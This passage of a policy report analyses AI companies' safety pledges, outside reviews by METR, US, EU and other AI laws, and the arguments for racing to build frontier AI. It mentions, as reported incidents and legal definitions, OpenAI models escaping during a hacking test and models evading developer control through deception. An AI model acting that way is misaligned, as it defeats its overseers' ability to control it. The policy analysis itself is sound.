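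A pledge like this needs a defined total, a schedule and someone outside the company who can see the records. Without them, OpenAI could miss its target and nobody outside could prove by how much.

### What the compliance checks found

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could give credit only for public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also score zero. Outsiders therefore could not confirm about half of what the companies had promised, but this does not show that the companies broke those promises.

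The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has a wider scope. Reviewers grade companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic again had the highest overall grade and led in every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI led because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and failed, as did the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came last. These grades compare companies with one another, so the top place does not mean a company is safe. In the previous edition, from December 2025, no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

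METR's reviews go further, because its staff assess whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

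Anthropic's next risk report, in August, ran to 186 pages. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to catch dangerous chemical and biological requests.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the misalignment part for METR that October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk had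 there been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This agreement is less reassuring than the word "low" implies. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, the case for their safety weakens as they become more capable. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. To its credit, it removed nothing, but readers would never see a review that a company had vetoed.

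Anthropic's policy requires it to publish its reasoning and sometimes to have outsiders review it, but only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to be convinced. Anthropic could therefore follow its procedures without proving its conclusions. METR's criticism in October did not oblige Anthropic to withdraw a model or even to rewrite the report.

In a review of its own compliance after the first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without these techniques, a dangerous model can look harmless. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and responded partly by loosening the rules, including the deadline it had missed. A company that reports a three-day delay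 is probably taking its procedures seriously, but Anthropic alone judged whether the lapses mattered.

### Safety cases and embedded evaluators

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

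Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. If one claim fails, the others may still hold. Critics can also identify exactly which part is weak, as METR did when it placed more trust in the limits of the models than in the safeguards.

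A safety case can restrain a company only if someone can reject it. In the nuclear industry, that is a regulator who can shut down the plant. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company's own leaders make the final decision, so they can approve a weak case when a launch is urgent, although they would have to leave a written record of the argument they accepted.

Embedded evaluators give outsiders a better view of such decisions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR ran in those two months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine the risk from AI agents that the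 companies use internally.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can demand redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls into those categories. These terms clearly improve on the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely, but they fall short of the freedom from editorial control that Nolan reported in September. Redactions can also remove a great deal, as they did in METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

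Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, mainly because it is not independent of Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of those companies' staff. It refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which can be worth a lot of money. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

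The criticism of METR's independence is only partly persuasive. Its reviewers have repeatedly published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, including the miscounted survey answer. Anthropic's policy also bars reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial stake in the company or having relatives, partners or housemates who work there, though they may have friends there. The objection about power is much stronger. An evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to word its criticism carefully, even if nobody threatens it. Anthropic seems to accept that governments should have a role, since it plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how they could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

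### Can a company bind itself with rules it can rewrite?

Critics argue that a promise does not constrain a company that can change it. The usual reply is that breaking or changing published rules hurts the company, because staff, customers, journalists and courts can compare the rules with what it does.

Written safety commitments sometimes bind. A company tends to keep one as long as following it hurts the business less than changing it would. Another week of testing costs little, and Anthropic accepted such a delay for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Halting development while rivals continue could cost billions of dollars, and Anthropic removed its promise to do so before it had to keep it. OpenAI's 20% computing pledge would also have been expensive to keep, because the team was competing with commercial work for scarce chips.

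Changing a rule has had few consequences so far. Newspapers and policy specialists criticised Anthropic in February for dropping its promise, but it still came first in the Future of Life Institute's index in the summer, and in November investors bought its shares at a valuation of about $1 trillion. Customers did not leave in visible numbers. This is partly because no frontier company had a stricter promise to stop, so nobody could punish Anthropic by moving to one that did.

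Companies face a growing legal risk if they don't follow their own safety frameworks. They may face claims that they misled investors or customers, and some governments now require frameworks by law. But companies have responded by writing separate documents to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and kept the practices that go beyond those rules in its older framework. The new document covers released models, but it covers internal models only where they might get around human oversight. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance document contains nothing binding about internal use. The strongest legal duties may therefore apply to the less demanding documents.

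Published rules still affect behaviour in smaller ways. Anthropic's policy requires it to report when its safeguards have differed from what it had described. A company without such a rule could keep quiet about a failure like the eleven-month classifier gap. Employees can report violations anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. These rules make it harder to neglect safeguards in secret, but they don't stop executives from openly taking a risk.

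Amodei made his broadest promise outside the policy. In November, he wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not say what evidence would change his mind or who else could make that judgement.

A company could bind itself more firmly without waiting for a law. Anthropic's board currently approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Anthropic could instead give the trust a veto over any change that weakens a safeguard, and announce such changes six months before they take effect. This would prevent it from dropping a rule just before a new model would violate it.

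## What policymakers say and what they enact

Politicians in Washington, Brussels, London and Beijing have all spoken about losing control of AI, but few governments have passed laws that address it. Law is the hardest test of seriousness, because a company can't rewrite a statute as it can its own safety policy. The European Union, California and New York have laws that give developers duties covering loss of control. The US Congress has passed no such law. In autumn 2026 President Trump went from calling the danger a hoax to accepting some guardrails, while still opposing robust regulation.

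### A federal order and its repeal

President Biden imposed the first binding federal duties on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order does not need Congress's approval, and the next president can cancel it. The order used a Cold War law on defence production to make companies report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They had to tell the government how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. The order explicitly covered loss of control, since its definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human oversight through deception. However, a company that reported such a model could continue training it.

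Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden's national security memorandum *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* had built on the order and set out how defence and intelligence agencies should use AI.

Biden's Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to test models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale. Developers submit their models voluntarily, and the centre can't block a release.

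The administration has given alignment some attention. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research into interpretability, control and robustness, which AI Forge now funds at universities. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to make sure that the systems they use are "robust, steerable, controllable", according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). Generals have an obvious interest in alignment because they need drones to turn back when ordered. But the memorandum protects only the government as a customer and puts no duty on companies that sell to everyone else.

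### What California requires

California came close to a much stricter law in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

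Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it regulated models by size and so could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. His stated reasons did not include doubt about the risk, and he wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which relies on disclosure. It took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company has to do the following:

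1. Publish a framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies, how it secures model weights, and how it handles dangers from using models internally. It must follow this framework and review it every year. If it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
2. Publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played.
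3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
4. Report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the authorities.
5. Give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and not punish those who do.

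California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One of the causes it lists is a model that evades the control of its developer or user, so the law addresses loss of control as well as misuse. It makes companies' safety frameworks enforceable, but lets each company decide what to promise in its framework.

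The Hugging Face hack shows how narrow the incident rules are. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the hack caused neither. OpenAI would also have to report a model that used deception to get around the company's controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happened in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test when they escaped, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the law required a report.

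Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine of that size can't deter such a company by itself, though a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators first passed it. The June 2025 version barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it close to SB 53. The amended law drops the ban on release and cuts the highest fine to $3 million, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. It takes effect in January 2027.

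### Congress and the states

Federal politicians have spent as much effort on stopping state AI laws as on writing their own. In July 2025, the Senate rejected a ten-year block on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal SB 53, but the threat of lawsuits can make other states hesitate to pass their own laws.

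Later proposals offered some federal regulation in exchange. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, which would block state laws on AI development for three years. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A separate House bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, had the number H.R. 9925 by July, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026).

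In the Senate, the majority leader John Thune, the Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on accounts from aides and a lobbyist. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators still disagreed about who should test the models, and they had not published a text.

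Cruz described the catastrophic risks as biological or nuclear threats, which are mostly dangers of misuse. He had also cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Other senators have been more direct about loss of control. In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require every advanced model to go through a federal evaluation programme before release. The programme would test for loss of control, and a developer that refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026.

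Congress can act quickly on AI when it agrees about the harm, as it did with the Take It Down Act, which is unrelated to alignment. The act makes websites remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The House passed it 409 to 2 in 2025, and Trump signed it that May.

### A voluntary federal review

Trump created his own review scheme on 2 June 2026, in the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, federal agencies develop a classified set of tests that measure how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

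The order lets developers choose whether to take part. Under one clause, nothing in the scheme authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order still unsettled companies that had counted on Trump to leave them alone. By late June some people in the industry were yearning for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

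For alignment, the scheme's main weakness is that its tests measure what a model can do to a computer network, not whether it obeys or deceives its developers. A deceptive model that was mediocre at hacking would escape review. Thirty days is also short, since testers reportedly needed two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities.

### Trump's autumn

After Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown over the weekend of 12 September, Trump could have supported binding rules with the industry's backing. Instead, on Monday 14 September, he called talk of AI's risks to humanity a hoax. He posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one, as Boak (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*. Yet his administration was evidently willing to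 restrain an AI company when it chose to. Trump said it had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things, and Boak notes that the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk and that one of the company's more advanced models had faced a temporary ban.

On 29 September Trump hosted the industry's leaders at the White House, where they signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

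- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

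This is more relevant to alignment than anything in the June order. On paper it also goes further than SB 53, which only requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators. But the accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Its text leaves open the possibility of making these measures law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

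The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to another White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). This makes official documents harder to interpret, because researchers use "superintelligence" for future systems far beyond human ability, and the government now uses nearly the same word for chatbots.

On 4 October, after meeting the companies' leaders, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Trump promised it would protect American lives and keep the country ahead, but he didn't say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

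By early November Trump was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed any robust regulation. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) adds that the United States had moved days earlier to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips.

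Trump's language had softened a good deal since September, but American developers had the same legal duties on 19 November as on 14 September. The softer language still has some value, because a president who has said that AI needs guardrails will find it harder to call a modest bill a hoax.

### The new Congress

Democrats won large majorities in Congress on 3 November. The law firm WilmerHale counted 256 House seats for Democrats to 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with some races undecided. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI, but mostly on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects hearings from January on chip exports, military AI and how companies test their models. It also expects questions about whether leadership and staff changes have weakened the federal testing centre.

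Passing a law will be harder than holding hearings. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill has to survive a presidential veto, and sees this as a chance for light regulation. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if Democrats won all the undecided seats and stayed united, they would need 24 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill of the kind Amodei wants therefore needs either Trump's consent or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

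### The European Union's duties for general-purpose models

The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act has covered general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model has to test it, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft.

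A code of practice explains how to comply. It lists loss of control as one of four risks that every developer of such a model must assess, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they obey the act.

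| Law | Duties apply from | Can the regulator withdraw a model? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Yes, from the EU market | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

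At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion, 2,000 times California's maximum fine. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but the company could still train and sell it outside the EU. These powers are a few months old, so it's too early to say how readily the Commission will use them.

Reports that Europe is postponing the AI Act usually concern parts other than its duties on systemic risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or grades exams, by up to 16 months. Critics had reason to see this as a retreat under pressure from industry and Washington, but the rules in question address discrimination and consumer harm. The proposal did not postpone the duties on systemic risk.

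### Britain and China

Britain has government experts on AI risk but no law requiring companies to cooperate with them. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to study loss of control, and its Alignment Project funds outside research on the problem, although the new name suggests that alignment had lost favour. Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily. In July 2024 the Labour government promised legal requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it then repeatedly delayed the bill.

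Chinese leaders discuss loss of control more openly than many Western commentators assume. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. That September, Chinese standards officials published a revised AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses the risk that AI escapes human control. But companies don't have to follow the framework.

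China's binding rules mainly target content rather than alignment. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and have to register their algorithms. The state can use these rules to keep a chatbot off the market, usually because of what it might say. The rules exempt models not offered to the public, so they would not cover an unreleased model that escaped from a laboratory.

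Chinese officials also reject foreign attempts to set the pace of China's AI development. ABC7 reported that Beijing objected when Amodei called in September for curbs on that development. A government can worry about losing control of AI and still suspect that an American chief executive's plan is meant to keep China behind.

### From Bletchley to the Security Council

The first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, produced the clearest joint statement on alignment, a declaration that imposed no obligations. In it, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named problems of control and "alignment with human intent" among the causes.

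Later summits moved away from safety. The Seoul summit in May 2024 still focused on it, and the companies promised there to publish frameworks. The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 called it an "action" summit instead of a safety summit, and Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. At the "impact" summit in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration mostly about access and economic benefits.

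The hacking incidents of that summer brought the subject back. On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI, which Altman attended. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that the two companies' leaders had recently described alarming scenarios, including in speeches to the United Nations. The council had been discussing AI since July 2023. It can adopt resolutions that bind every country, but the United States and China can each veto them. No binding agreement on AI had followed by early December.

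### What officials tell researchers

Public speeches are poor evidence of what politicians believe, because they are aimed at voters, donors and foreign governments, and surveys are scarce. The political scientist Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and most supported government oversight. Republican support for regulation rose to a majority between the two surveys. Many officials felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI. But local officials don't write the rules for frontier models, and the surveys predate the AI agents that alarmed Congress in 2026.

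ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, has rougher evidence about national legislators. One of its staff, Leticia García Martínez, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 and found that most knew AI mainly from occasional use of a chatbot. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the group's call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The signatories are a self-selected minority, since the two main houses have about 1,450 members and some signatories sit in other assemblies. Still, the evidence suggests that some politicians had been silent because nobody had explained the problem to them.

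### Explaining the lack of law

Disbelief in the danger explains some of the inaction in Washington. Sacks has dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and there is no reason to think he is pretending. But disbelief doesn't explain Newsom's veto, the federal money for research on control, or the word "alignment" in the White House accord. Many politicians who have held back accept that there is a danger but disagree about how large it is or what to do about it.

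Competition with China is the reason they give most often. It is a serious argument against limiting the pace of AI development, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to report incidents or admit auditors, which would take them very little time. The administration has not followed the argument consistently, since it approved sales of AI chips to China that would help Chinese companies catch up. Democrats are investigating that decision, according to WilmerHale. The rivalry can even encourage legislation. *Media Monitor* (2026) cites a Newsweek report that competition with China was producing unusually broad agreement in Congress on AI bills.

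The effect of lobbying is easiest to see where a bill was weakened before it was signed. New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on unsafe releases after technology companies fought the bill. After lobbying by companies such as Mistral, France, Germany and Italy tried in late 2023 to replace binding EU rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, but failed. Campaign money now adds to the pressure. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Well-funded lobbying does not always succeed, as the 99 to 1 vote in the Senate showed.

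Politicians may also protect the industry without any lobbying. ABC News notes that AI has been a major driver of recent American growth and that Trump has struck deals that tie the economy more closely to technology companies. A president who expects voters to blame him for a falling stock market has his own reason to avoid a rule that might slow the boom. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this motive from the influence of lobbying, because both would lead to the same decision.

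Lack of expertise probably affects what governments write into law more than whether they legislate. Few legislators could design a safe aircraft, yet they regulate aviation through an agency that employs engineers. An AI regulator would also need technical experts, and a government that lets its experts go lacks expertise partly by choice. The United States has been losing some of its experts. WilmerHale mentions staff and budget cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency.

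A simpler explanation, suggested by the 2026 campaign, is that loss of control competes for attention with harms voters already feel. Parents can describe what a chatbot said to their child, and voters can see their electricity bills. Cruz put child safety ahead of catastrophic risks, and judging by the campaign, many voters would agree.

The next Congress could help distinguish between these explanations. A bill that only required developers to report serious incidents and admit auditors would not slow them down much, and six companies have already accepted outside audits in the accord. If Trump vetoed such a bill, competition with China would not explain the veto well.

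## Reasons given for building what one calls dangerous

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he added, someone other than Google should do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. According to Frontier Voices, a website about the AI industry, Amodei later left OpenAI because he was not convinced that it had "a real and serious conviction" about safety. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. All three men thought AI was dangerous, and each new company gave the existing ones another competitor.

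Amodei has defended this kind of reasoning at length. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not any particular company takes part.
2. The size of the risk depends on who builds it and how.
3. A company has much influence over how others build AI only if it is at or near the frontier.
4. A careful company should therefore build powerful AI.

### The argument premise by premise

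The claim that someone will build it anyway is hard to dispute for a single company. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would carry on, and most of Anthropic's engineers would soon have new jobs. The claim is weaker for the leading companies as a group, because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. Governments have so far kept scientists from cloning people, although Scottish researchers cloned a sheep in 1996. However, human cloning never offered the prospect of trillions of dollars or a stronger army. Amodei replies that stopping AI is infeasible because authoritarian states would build it.

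The premise also leaves out timing. A company that brings powerful AI forward by two years makes a difference even if someone else would have built it eventually, because alignment researchers have two fewer years to work before it arrives.

In support of the second premise, Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. The best objection is that care may not reduce the risk enough when nobody knows how to align a system far more capable than people. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says Amodei has to believe that good operations and moderate caution will also be enough later, because nothing else would justify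 Anthropic's strategy.

The third premise is the easiest to check against events. Anthropic was behind OpenAI when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar frameworks within eight months. A company therefore did not need to be in the lead for others to copy it. Amodei concedes in a footnote that his strategy still works from behind, but less powerfully. Mowshowitz concludes that a company could do the same from second place or from a tie for first.

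Amodei's reply, that a leader has more influence over others, is plausible but hard to measure. A close second also has to keep up with a leader that may be speeding up, so it might train almost the same models a few months later. That would still help a little, because the leader would no longer have a rival right behind it.

Some people have influence without building anything. METR's staff can study Anthropic's internal models without training a competing one, and state legislators have imposed duties on every frontier company. Researchers need access to strong models to study how they misbehave, and for years the surest way to get it was to work for a company that built them. Embedded evaluators weaken the case for building models to get that access, but only while the companies give them access.

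Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the company's good influence outweighs the harm it does by speeding up the race. Amodei admits this tension, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Suppose that the first company to build very powerful AI determines what happens, that a careful company would cause a catastrophe 5% of the time and the others 20%, and that the careful company has a one in four chance of being first if it takes part.

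| What happens | Risk if the careful company is first | Risk if another company is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful company stays out | – | 20% | 20% |
| It takes part, and nothing else changes | 5% | 20% | 16.3% |
| It takes part, and the faster race raises every risk by a quarter | 6.3% | 25% | 20.3% |
| The same, but rivals copy its precautions and cut their risk by a fifth | 6.3% | 20% | 16.6% |

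The numbers are invented, but they show what the disagreement is about. Taking part lowers the risk by almost four percentage points, and a faster race cancels that reduction. The careful company then does good only if it changes how its rivals behave, so Amodei's case depends heavily on the race to the top.

### Race to the top

Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean that a company shows that responsible practices are possible, then uses market pressure to spread them. He says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt published safety methods, good practices attract talented people, and detailed risk reports help the public judge the whole industry.

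Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that once a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He thinks people underestimate such effects because they happen out of sight. He also says that customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure.

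The mechanism makes sense, since the companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. Mowshowitz calls it a "cool dynamic" but objects that candidates may cite X because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would lead a rival to overestimate how much X matters to recruits. Amodei also does not name a practice that spread this way, so outsiders have to take his account on trust.

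A better public example is OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators, which came within hours of Anthropic's (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). But that commitment did not require either company to slow down. More demanding promises have not spread in the same way. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone, METR's Chris Painter told TIME that the company was moving into "triage mode" and warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises without any single moment that sets off alarms.

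The spread of safeguards that depend on what rivals do suggests that companies can copy looser rules as well as stricter ones. Job candidates also can't easily reward a practice they can't see from outside, such as the share of computing power a company devotes to alignment.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that Anthropic has to build ever more capable models to lead on safety from the front, which induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", and if that is right, the trade-off is a bad one. The race to the top brings other companies closer to safety only if the best company is careful enough. Otherwise, rivals could match its practices completely and the danger would remain.

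### A game for two companies

Companies may keep racing even if they would all prefer to go slower. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the start of this report, has one rival, and each chooses to slow down or to race. The points below show how good each outcome is for Larkfield, and the rival is in the same position.

| Larkfield's choice | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
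| Slow | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

If the rival slows, Larkfield gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, Larkfield gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is one point better whatever the rival does, and the rival reasons in the same way. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Coxon's description of Anthropic's staff as locked in a race fits it well.

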